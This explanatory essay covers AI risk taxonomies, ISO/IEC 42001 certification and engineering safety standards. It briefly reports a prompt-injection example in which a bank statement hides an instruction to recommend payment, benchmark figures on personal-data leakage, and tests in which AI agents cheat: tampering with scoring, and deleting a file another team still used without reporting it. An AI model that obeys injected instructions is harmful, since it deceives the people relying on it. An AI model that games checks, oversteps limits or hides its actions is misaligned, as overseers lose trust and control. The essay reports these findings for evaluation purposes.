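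In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how much work remains after someone names a risk. They count at least 74 taxonomies, or classified lists, of AI risks. They argue that almost all of these only list risks, and that a taxonomy nobody can turn into tests "functions as a glossary". Their company, Eticas, sells audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but their worked example supports it.

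The risk in the example is that a model reveals personal data. The test gives the model somebody's email address and then checks whether the model discloses it. The figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and concern an early version of GPT-4:

- With no examples in the prompt, the model disclosed the address in 0% of trials.
- With one example of a model disclosing such data, it did so in 51% of trials.
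- With three examples, it did so in 84%.

A supplier that ran only the first test could report that the model does not leak personal data, and an auditor who ran all three could report that it leaks most of the time. The average, 45%, would describe neither ordinary use nor a determined attack. Eticas grades by the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

The grade also depends on where Eticas sets its thresholds. The highest severity starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for data that a user has entered, but at 30% for data that the model memorised in training, because the user has no way of knowing about that exposure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt and keep those for most other risks private. Two auditors could therefore use the same public definition and run the same test but give different grades.

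Even without fixed tests and limits, NIST's 2023 framework might lead organisations to build safer systems. When NIST published the framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

### The value of shared terms

Common definitions make it possible to count incidents consistently across organizations. If one housing office records a wrongful refusal as a software error, another records it as a complaint, and a third doesn't record it because a caseworker signed the letter, nobody can tell whether the assistant is getting worse. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among its areas for future work.

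The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day, NIST's main AI page was headed "Super intelligence", although the framework listed on it kept its old name.

Dickey warns in *AI by any other name* that organisations may now meet "SI" in federal documents while their contracts and policies still use "AI". The order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so for now the two terms cover the same systems. A buyer and a supplier can fairly easily resolve the mismatch by adding a line to their contract. The housing office's contract has a harder problem, because its parties use "risk" to mean two different things and may not notice until they disagree about an update.

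Lists of risks can also alert people to hazards they would otherwise miss. The Eticas taxonomy distinguishes three ways personal data can leak, including from one customer of a shared system to another. Eticas has no test for that kind of leak yet, and the taxonomy leaves its test entry blank. A housing office that shares its supplier's system with other cities could see from this that passing the existing tests doesn't show whether data can leak from one customer to another.

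In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and intends it as "a common language" for later standards. Earlier in the year, Schlenoff wrote in slides for an ANSI event that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. One known attack is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model inside a document. For example, a claimant could upload a bank statement with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to recommend payment. The office's test on 2,000 past claims would probably not have caught this, because few of those claimants had any reason to include instructions for an AI.

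## What a certificate for the organisation shows about its products

Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, though not to NIST's framework, and the hospital's triage supplier holds a certificate. This means an independent auditor has examined the supplier's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to run its AI work. Some large AI companies are certified too, including Anthropic, which makes its certificate available on its website, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

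### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as in ISO 9001 and in ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard.

| Clause | What the triage supplier has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which of its activities the management system covers, and whose needs it has to consider |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it |
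| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments it has planned |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, have top management review them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes |

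Clause 6 matters most for product safety. ISO/IEC require criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but each organisation writes its own. Say the supplier decides that its tool may rank at most 5 in every 1,000 urgent patients as non-urgent, but finds 8 in testing. It then has to choose a risk treatment, perhaps a rule that sends everyone with chest pain straight to a nurse. Designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is what remains with the safeguards in place.

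The supplier can choose between two definitions of "risk". The standard's definition covers good and bad effects, as ISO 31000's does, but a note allows organisations to use the one in Guide 51, which covers only harm. The finance director and the tenants' association in the housing example could therefore both have run certified management systems.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, by Dhiman's count. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. The list includes controls for AI policy, roles and assessing impacts. Organisations do not have to adopt all 38. They first work out which controls they need, then compare these with Annex A to check that they have not missed any.

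The supplier lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each one. It may leave out a control, even for a single product, because its own risk assessment found that control unnecessary, and it can add controls of its own. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have rather different safeguards.

The impact assessment comes closest to addressing whether a particular deployed system is safe. The supplier has to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account "the specific technical and societal context where the AI system is deployed". A supplier that did this thoroughly would ask the hospital about its patients and night staffing. The supplier must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment, but no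 result obliges it to withhold the product. It also decides which outsiders may see the assessment.

Manimbo writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". Manimbo is a manager at Schellman, the certifier that audited AWS, so this statement does not come from a hostile critic.

### What the auditor looks at

The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In the first, which typically takes a day or two, the auditor reviews the design of the management system, including its policies and documents. In the second, which typically takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, observes processes and collects evidence that the controls operate. Dhiman notes that certificates usually last three years, with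 a surveillance audit every year.

Auditors with three weeks can't read everything, so they work from samples. If the supplier has twelve products, they might pull the risk assessments for three of them and trace one risk from the assessment to its control, then to the records of that control in use. If they pick the three products at random, they have a one in four chance of looking at the triage tool.

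Even if the auditors pick the tool, they are looking for departures from the standard and from the supplier's own rules. A missing risk assessment would be a nonconformity. But a complete assessment might show that the tool misses 4 urgent patients in 1,000 and that a manager has signed to accept the risk. Because that is within the supplier's limit of 5, the auditors would have no obvious reason to object, although the hospital might.

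ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. Every auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years and spent at least one year on work related to AI. The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls, the client's sector and the technology it uses. Certifiers may not advise a client on AI management, carry out its internal audits or outsource the certification work.

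Experienced AI auditors are presumably still scarce. Audit team leaders are required to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs into 2027, three information-security audits can count instead.

Before the audit, the certifier also asks whether the client will withhold any confidential information, such as source code or raw data, and then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. Often it probably can, since test records may show that a supplier tests its software even if the auditors never see the code. But the hospital cannot assume that anyone on the audit team has seen the tool's code or data, or run the tool.

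### Reading the scope line

The scope line of a certificate describes the part of the organisation's work that the certifier audited. Three invented examples show how much depends on the wording:

- "Development and support of AI products for emergency care" probably covers the triage tool.
- "Provision of the ClearNote dictation service" does not, even if the same company makes both.
- "Use of AI systems in customer service and finance" covers software that the supplier's own staff use, and nothing that it sells.

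The company name on the certificate can also mislead. In ISO/IEC 42001, "organization" refers only to the part of a larger body that is within the management system's scope. That part could be one department, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The certificate may not cover the triage tool if a subsidiary built it or the supplier recently bought it from another company.

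AWS's certificate, for example, covers its AI management process only for a specified list of services, and AWS tells customers in its *ISO 42001 FAQs* that they are not "automatically certified by association". If the triage tool runs on one of those services, the certificate gives the hospital some evidence of how AWS manages that service, but none of how the supplier manages the tool.

The scope can also include a product that no auditor has looked at, because the supplier released it after the last visit or the auditors sampled other products. The AIQI Consortium thinks that even a new company that is "not yet fully operational" may be able to get a certificate if it can show that it has suitable procedures and structures. Such a company might have no finished product for auditors to look at.

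ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A buyer can use this to check whether the supplier has since changed its controls. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier that prints "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the triage tool's login screen is therefore acting against its own certificate. To put a mark on the tool, the supplier would need a product certification scheme, though ISO/IEC allow such a scheme to reuse the management audit to avoid repeating checks.

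### From a well-run company to a safe product

A salesperson may still tell the hospital that it can trust the triage tool because the company is certified. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The supplier has good processes for managing the risks of AI.
2. It applied them to this version of the tool.
3. The processes caught the faults that matter, and the supplier dealt with them.
4. The risk that remains is acceptable on this hospital's wards.

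The audit mainly checks whether good processes exist, and a certificate is decent evidence that they do. Competent outside auditors spent days or weeks looking for gaps, and they will return within a year.

The certificate is weaker evidence that the supplier applied the processes to this version of the triage tool. The auditors may have sampled other products, and even if they looked at the tool, the supplier may have updated it several times since.

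Whether the processes catch the important faults is mostly a technical question. An auditor can confirm that the supplier tests for missed emergencies, but would need to know a lot about emergency medicine to tell whether the test cases resemble this hospital's patients. ISO/IEC require organisations to evaluate whether their measures work, and a note to the definition of "control" says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Epic, for example, had validated its sepsis model, which would have satisfied an auditor who asked only whether validation had taken place, but Epic's way of counting cases made the result less useful to hospitals.

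The audit can establish that the supplier's managers accepted the remaining risk. Those managers won't be the patients exposed to it, and they may never have visited the emergency department. If the hospital tolerates 2 missed patients per 1,000 and the supplier tolerates 5, the supplier can run its management system perfectly and still deliver a tool that is unsafe on these wards.

A rough calculation shows how far the certificate can take a buyer. If all four premises are true, the tool is safe. It could also be safe by luck, without good processes, so the premises give only a lower bound:

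$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_{\text{processes}} \times p_{\text{applied}} \times p_{\text{faults}} \times p_{\text{risk}}$$

Each factor is the probability of one premise, given that the earlier premises are true. Suppose the hospital knows little about the supplier and starts with 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The bound is the product of these, about 0.24. The certificate might raise the probability of good processes to 0.95 and the probability that the supplier applied them to 0.85, which would raise the bound to about 0.34. But an audit that made both of those premises certain could not raise the bound above 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 unless it also gave the hospital reason to raise the other two probabilities. All of these numbers are invented, and the maximum would be higher for a hospital with a better opinion of the supplier's testing.

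### Breast implants from a certified manufacturer

In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany made by a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Two years later the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. Schmitt had the implants removed. Because PIP had become insolvent, she sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had checked PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body, an outside organisation that carries out checks required by EU product law.

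PIP had a certified quality system but did not apply it honestly to the implants it sold. Checks on the system did not reveal this in time to protect Schmitt.

Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that the directive on medical devices then in force gave a certifier, or "notified body", no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records (*Schmitt*, C-219/15). If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the certifier had to take all the steps needed to meet its responsibilities for restricting or withdrawing the certificate. *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017), by the London barristers' chambers Henderson Chambers, adds that the certifier had some discretion in how it worked but owed a general duty of due diligence.

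Testing an implant would have been an obvious way to get that evidence, because it could have revealed the wrong silicone. Purchase records might also have shown what PIP was really buying. But the certifier had no general duty to check either. A certifier that did only what was required would have had to rely on someone else, perhaps a surgeon or a whistleblower, to report the problem.

The directive did not give patients a direct or unrestricted claim against the certifier either, as the law firm Bristows explains. Women have had to pursue their claims under national law, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* discusses what the ruling meant for those claims. AI certifiers may not be in the same legal position, because the court was interpreting one directive on medical devices. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to have insurance or equivalent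 cover, but according to a note, this "is not product liability".

PIP is an extreme case, and most suppliers with a weak product are not committing fraud. A determined cheat can also defeat a product test by sending the laboratory a good sample. Still, the checks on PIP were in one respect closer to the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is, because they were part of the legal procedure by which the manufacturer declared that its implants conformed. If PIP could hide the wrong silicone despite checks on a quality system tied to one kind of device, a certificate for a company's overall AI management deserves at least as much caution.

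Unannounced audits have since become part of the EU's checks on medical devices. They may not last. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the German certifiers' association objects that the European Commission's planned reform would largely abolish them. (Its members do this work and would lose some of it.)

### Two Google models

Products from the same company can differ a great deal without any fraud. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

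Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer who knew only that Google had made a model could not have predicted which rate to expect. Faisal reports wide margins of error, such as an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. That uncertainty can change the order of models with similar scores, but it does not explain a gap of almost 55 percentage points.

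The comparison does not test certification, because the models belong to different generations and Google may have improved its processes between them. That is little reassurance to someone relying on a certificate, because a three-year certificate can easily span two generations of models. Scores also vary within a generation, from 8.0% to 19.5% among the Gemini 4 models.

The maker is still relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that cheating rates differed by company in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8% to 9.1%.

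But the order of the two companies changed between tests. Anthropic's models did better in the British tests, while OpenAI had the four lowest rates in Gray Swan's, which used newer models and different tasks. Google's newest models did worse than both companies' models on cheating but were among the best at resisting prompt injection. A company can be good at preventing one kind of fault and mediocre at preventing another, so a general assessment of its management is a poor guide to any single risk.

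Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### The case for certifying organisations

An advocate of management standards could reply that the Google figures support them. The 62.8% applies to one model and will be of little use once Google replaces it. Nobody can test a version that does not exist yet, but the company's processes will shape every future version. A hospital that signs a five-year contract for a triage tool is buying dozens of future updates, so it has reason to care how the supplier will produce them.

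The requirement for corrective action shows how this should work. Suppose the triage tool misses heart attacks in women because their symptoms are often less typical. ISO/IEC define corrective action as removing the cause of a nonconformity and preventing it from happening again, so the supplier would have to do more than add examples to the training data. It would also have to ask why nobody had tested the tool separately on women. If it changes its testing rules as a result, its other products benefit too, which a laboratory could not have achieved by testing only the triage tool.

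Many product failures also start with a decision somebody in the organisation made. People at PIP chose the silicone that went into its implants, and people at Epic chose how to count sepsis cases. Auditors who look at how a company makes and reviews such decisions may spot a problem before it shows up in a product. ISO/IEC also expect an audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed.

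This is a good argument for having management standards, and the hospital should prefer a supplier that has learned from its mistakes. It is less convincing as a reason to skip tests of the current version, since good processes would themselves include such tests. There is also a gap just where the argument needs support. The AIQI Consortium says that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it or changes the underlying technology. For now, each supplier largely decides for itself how to check an update. (Companies covered by the EU's AI Act also have a separate European standard to consider, EN 18286, which appeared in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.)

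ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so no three-year certificate has yet run its full term, and there is no long record of whether certified suppliers build safer products.

Comparing certified suppliers with uncertified ones could mislead. Suppose 100 certified suppliers have 10 serious incidents in a year and 100 uncertified ones have 20. Certification might have halved the number, or careful companies might be more likely to seek a certificate. A better study would follow similar companies from before some of them became certified. It would also need incident counts collected by someone outside the companies, because a supplier that starts looking for failures under clause 10 may record more of them even as its products get safer.

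If certified suppliers have fewer incidents, the certificate is a useful signal to the hospital, whether certification made them careful or only identified the careful ones. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know which explanation is right. If certification only identifies careful companies, the signal could disappear once careless companies have to get certificates too.

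## How engineering safety standards judge one product

Outside AI, standards often do determine whether a particular product passes or fails. For example, the European Commission has issued detailed specifications for tests that diagnose HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that these specifications set the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, the metrics to record, and the thresholds the test must exceed to pass.

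This works because all HIV tests do the same job. A committee whose standard covers everything from train brakes to chemical plants cannot choose one threshold for all of them, so it standardises the steps towards a verdict and leaves the verdict to people who know the product. The steps are much the same across industries:

1. Define the product and the conditions in which people will use it.
2. Work out what could go wrong and how it could hurt someone.
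3. Set a target for each risk.
4. Show that the product meets the targets.
5. Record the residual risk and decide whether to accept it.

### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives emergency shutdown systems and automatic train stops as examples. Such a system has sensors, a computer, and a device that acts, such as a valve or a brake.

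Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise to a dangerous level about once every ten years. The owner decides that an explosion should happen no more than once in 20,000 years. If a shutdown system is the only protection, the highest tolerable probability that it fails when needed is

$$\frac{\text{tolerable explosions per year}}{\text{dangerous pressure rises per year}}=\frac{0.00005}{0.1}=0.0005$$

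or one failure in 2,000 emergencies. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
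| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The shutdown system needs SIL 3. But if the reactor also has an independent relief valve that works 99 times out of 100, the shutdown system has to prevent an explosion only once in 1,000 years. It can then fail one time in 20, so SIL 1 is enough. The same shutdown system could therefore be adequate for one reactor and inadequate for another.

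This is why the standard does not assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to any particular safety function. The draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), leaves that choice to people with detailed knowledge of the application. IEC also does not allow a final SIL for only part of a safety function. A supplier can sell a sensor suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, but the SIL applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve.

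The most demanding target that IEC allows for a single system in continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Nobody can test a product for that long. For hardware, engineers can calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes people made in specifying or writing it, and IEC says the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets developers claim they have reached the target if they meet all the standard's requirements, including those on avoiding and controlling mistakes.

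For software, then, the failure rate is partly inferred from how people did the work, as defenders of certificates for organisations could fairly point out. But IEC's requirements apply to the work on one safety function, starting from the hazards of one piece of equipment, and engineers must validate the installed system. If they later modify it, they must return to the appropriate earlier step and continue from there.

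### ISO 14971 and the manufacturer's criteria

ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, covers risk management for medical devices. (prEN 18228, a draft European standard, does so for AI systems.) Here the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk. A common tool is a matrix like those that Pouget and Zuhdi describe. The supplier of the hospital's triage tool might use this one, which is invented:

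| Severity of harm | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Reduce further | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Injury that needs treatment | Acceptable | Reduce further | Unacceptable |
| Temporary discomfort | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce further |

The supplier rates the likelihood that a patient will die because the tool overlooks a heart attack as "possible". That risk is unacceptable, so the supplier adds a rule that sends everyone with chest pain straight to a nurse. The rule makes such deaths unlikely, but the risk is still in the "reduce further" box. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that a manufacturer with such a residual risk must show that its safeguards match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk.

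The manufacturer also decides whether "unlikely" means one death in 10,000 patients or one in a million, so it is as free to choose its limits as a supplier is under ISO/IEC 42001. But a device manufacturer has to assess each product, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration apply their own criteria for safety and effectiveness, so they can still reject a device that the manufacturer's risk matrix rates as acceptable.

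According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to draw on the analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect hazardous situations. A supplier that replaced the language model inside its triage tool would need to do this evaluation before drawing on its analysis of the old version.

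### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

US aviation guidance from 1988 sets a limit of one per billion flight hours on failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The regulator chose this limit, so a manufacturer cannot relax it for a weak design. But a fixed limit gives the manufacturer no reason to make a product safer once it has passed, even if the improvement would cost very little.

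The UK nuclear industry applies the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

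Suppose a new safeguard would cut the risk of a death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for 25 years. On average it would prevent

$$25\times(0.00005-0.00001)=0.001\text{ deaths}$$

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the safeguard is worth about £2,000. An operator should clearly install it for £1,000 and need not do so for £10 million. At £5,000 the answer is less obvious, because British practice expects operators to spend more than the calculated benefit unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. (The costs and benefits are invented.)

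European transport regulation uses a third principle, GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Under it, a new signalling system must not introduce more risk than the existing one. A hospital could use the same principle and require the triage tool to miss no more emergencies than its nurses do now. The hospital would avoid an argument about how many missed emergencies are tolerable. But it would have to find out how many the nurses miss, and if they miss a lot, a poor tool could pass.

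A related rule lets a product be worse in one respect if it is better in another. For example, the triage tool might miss three more strokes a year but ten fewer heart attacks. It would miss fewer of these emergencies in total, but people at high risk of a stroke could reasonably object.

### Capability thresholds

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards, withhold the model or stop developing it. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta linked its thresholds to decisions such as "do not release", and Anthropic linked each threshold to a set of safety and security measures.

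Capability thresholds use a model's abilities as a proxy for its risk. A model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus gets the same test score whether its developer offers it to ten vetted laboratories or to the general public, although the probability of an epidemic differs. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that capability thresholds often leave out such factors outside the model, including who might want to misuse it.

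There are good reasons to test a general-purpose model's abilities instead of estimating its risk. The model has no single use for which someone could estimate the risk, and nobody has a record of past AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate. A company can at least test abilities before release. Some researchers are trying to work out risks from abilities by splitting a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, into steps and estimating how much an AI model would raise the chance of success at each one. They have built nine such risk models for cyberattacks.

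The thresholds have gaps even as limits on ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, because a test may underestimate a model's abilities and users may find ways around its safeguards. Companies often leave this margin out. Ziosi and colleagues (2025) point out that it is also unclear whether "high" means the same level of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons, even within one company's framework. The frameworks mostly treat each risk separately, without a rule for deciding when several moderate risks add up to too much risk overall.

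Some developers instead assess how much risk a new model adds compared with what is already available. This resembles GAMAB, but the baseline can move, since it may be the company's previous model or a competitor's latest one. The comparison may also allow a small increase in risk, which the railway rule does not. If each release may be 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases can raise the risk by 63% ($1.05^{10}\approx1.63$), even though every release passed its own comparison.

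### Why learned components are harder to check

Engineers can completely specify a shutdown system that must close a valve if the pressure exceeds 10 bar, but nobody can write an equally complete rule for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers train a model on examples instead, so testers have no full specification to compare the software with. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), includes this among the main problems in checking AI.

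Faults in machine-learning systems are also hard to locate. Engineers can take conventional software apart, test each piece against its own requirements and then test the pieces together. Pouget and Zuhdi compare such software to an engine and most machine-learning systems to the human body. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, no single line of code is wrong. The developers can add pictures of wheelchairs and retrain the model, but they then have to check that it still recognises cyclists.

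An alternative to testing is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that software has a certain property for every permitted input. But *Science of Safe AI* concludes that it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. An engineer can prove that a small change in brightness never changes the detector's answer for a given picture, but proving that the detector finds every pedestrian would first require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

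A model that keeps learning after release is also harder to assess, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. ISO/IEC warn that more data can even make such a model worse in rare but critical situations, because common cases come to dominate the data.

AI causes only some of these problems. Hand-written driving software would also run into unforeseen situations, so Nolte and colleagues want engineers to first analyse how the vehicle should behave, regardless of the technology, and then look for faults specific to the AI. This would at least prevent a team from retraining a model when the problem is in the requirements.

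The software part of the current (2010) edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, and some other standards forbid it. That policy is workable for a shutdown valve, but it would rule out most driverless cars, which rely on machine learning to recognise their surroundings.

### Newer standards for AI and automated vehicles

A car can hit someone even though every part works as designed. Its camera may perform poorly in low sun, or its designers may have forgotten about horse riders. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers such cases in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it look for weaknesses in the specification or the performance, and for the conditions that would turn each weakness into a hazard.

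ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers the AI components themselves. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. It provides for requirements on training data and for monitoring the AI throughout the vehicle's life. But it relies on an existing safety analysis of the whole vehicle, and Nolte and colleagues object that it gives no specific method for connecting the two analyses. A team may know that its detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians in test pictures without knowing how many collisions per million kilometres this implies.

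TR 5469 applies to all sectors. It provides information but sets no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for class III.

The report also covers avoiding the problem by putting a conventional safety system around the AI. For example, a learned program can steer a robot arm if a simple light barrier cuts the power whenever someone comes within reach. The safety of the people nearby then depends mainly on the barrier, which engineers can check with the usual methods. This solution needs a safe state to fall back on. A robot arm is harmless when it stops, but if a triage tool stops, somebody still has to assess the waiting patients.

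ISO/IEC's 2024 report remains current while SC 42 works on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to DIN's catalogue entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, developers are to use Part 1 with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would apply on its own to class I software and in combination with this successor, TS 22440, to class II software. It would not apply to class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. Until then, the second edition, from 2010, stays in force.

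### A safety case for a shuttle bus

When a standard sets no pass mark for a product, the developer can still use a safety case to argue that the product is safe enough and let others challenge the argument. The example below builds on a scenario from Nolte and colleagues and uses invented figures.

A city wants to run a driverless shuttle on a straight street with one lane in each direction and parked vehicles along both sides. The developer's top claim is that version 5.1 of the shuttle will injure fewer pedestrians per kilometre on this street than the buses it replaces. The context is daytime service in dry weather, at no more than 15 km/h beside parked vehicles. Five sub-claims support the top claim:

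| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the ways in which the shuttle could hit a pedestrian | Hazard analysis, accident records for the street |
| The shuttle can stop for someone who steps out between parked vehicles | Braking calculation, 300 track trials with dummies |
| It stops safely if a sensor or computer breaks | Failure analysis, tests with deliberately disconnected parts |
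| The collisions that remain are rarer than those of the buses | Bus accident figures, simulations of the shuttle |
| The operator will notice if an assumption proves wrong | Monitoring plan, authority to withdraw the shuttles |

For the second sub-claim, the developer calculates the stopping distance. If the shuttle travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then slows at rate $a$, it needs

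$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 15 km/h (4.2 metres per second), with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle travels about 3.8 metres before stopping. In the team's measurements, a pedestrian between parked cars became visible when the shuttle was at least 5 metres away. The shuttle therefore stops in time, and it did so in all 300 trials.

Then an assessor spends a morning on the street and notices delivery vans, whereas the team took its measurements beside ordinary cars. A van can hide a pedestrian until the shuttle is only 3 metres away, which is less than the stopping distance. The evidence no longer supports the second sub-claim or the top claim. The 300 successful trials don't help, because the team ran all of them with cars.

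The fault is in the specification, which does not cover the area behind tall vehicles. The brakes and the learned pedestrian detector both work as intended. The team could make the shuttle slow to 10 km/h whenever it passes a van, which would cut the stopping distance to about 2.2 metres. But the safety case would then need another sub-claim, that the shuttle can recognise vans, supported by tests and by training data that includes vans. The safety case would be simpler if the shuttle slowed beside every parked vehicle, though the journey would take longer.

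The shuttle may still be safer than a bus, since bus drivers can't see through vans either. Its safety hasn't been verified, which doesn't mean it is unsafe, but the city should not start the service based on the developer's claim.

### What UL 4600 assesses

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases of this kind. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020 for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles, and issued a third edition in 2023. To conform, a developer must produce a safety case, address long lists of topics that such cases tend to neglect, and have someone independent assess the result. The developer must also keep checking the case's assumptions once the vehicles are on the road.

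UL set no maximum collision rate, no minimum number of test kilometres and no pass mark for a pedestrian detector. The assessor judges whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence. In the shuttle's case, the assessor could reject the argument because of the vans without deciding how many collisions are tolerable. Two developers could both conform even if one claimed to match human drivers and the other claimed to be ten times safer.

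Conformity with UL 4600 therefore gives the city a reason to believe the developer's claim, whatever that claim is. This comes much closer than a management certificate to a verdict on a deployed system, because the claim covers one version on one street and includes a limit. But the city still has to read the claim. If a school opens halfway along the route, a claim based on the old mix of pedestrians may no longer be good enough. IEC takes a similar view in its draft, which treats a safety case as one way to show that a system meets the requirements "in the intended operational environment".

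### Objections to safety cases

People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias, and would rather have engineers look for ways the system is dangerous. The shuttle team's testing largely fits her criticism, since the team repeated a favourable trial 300 times but never parked a van on the track.

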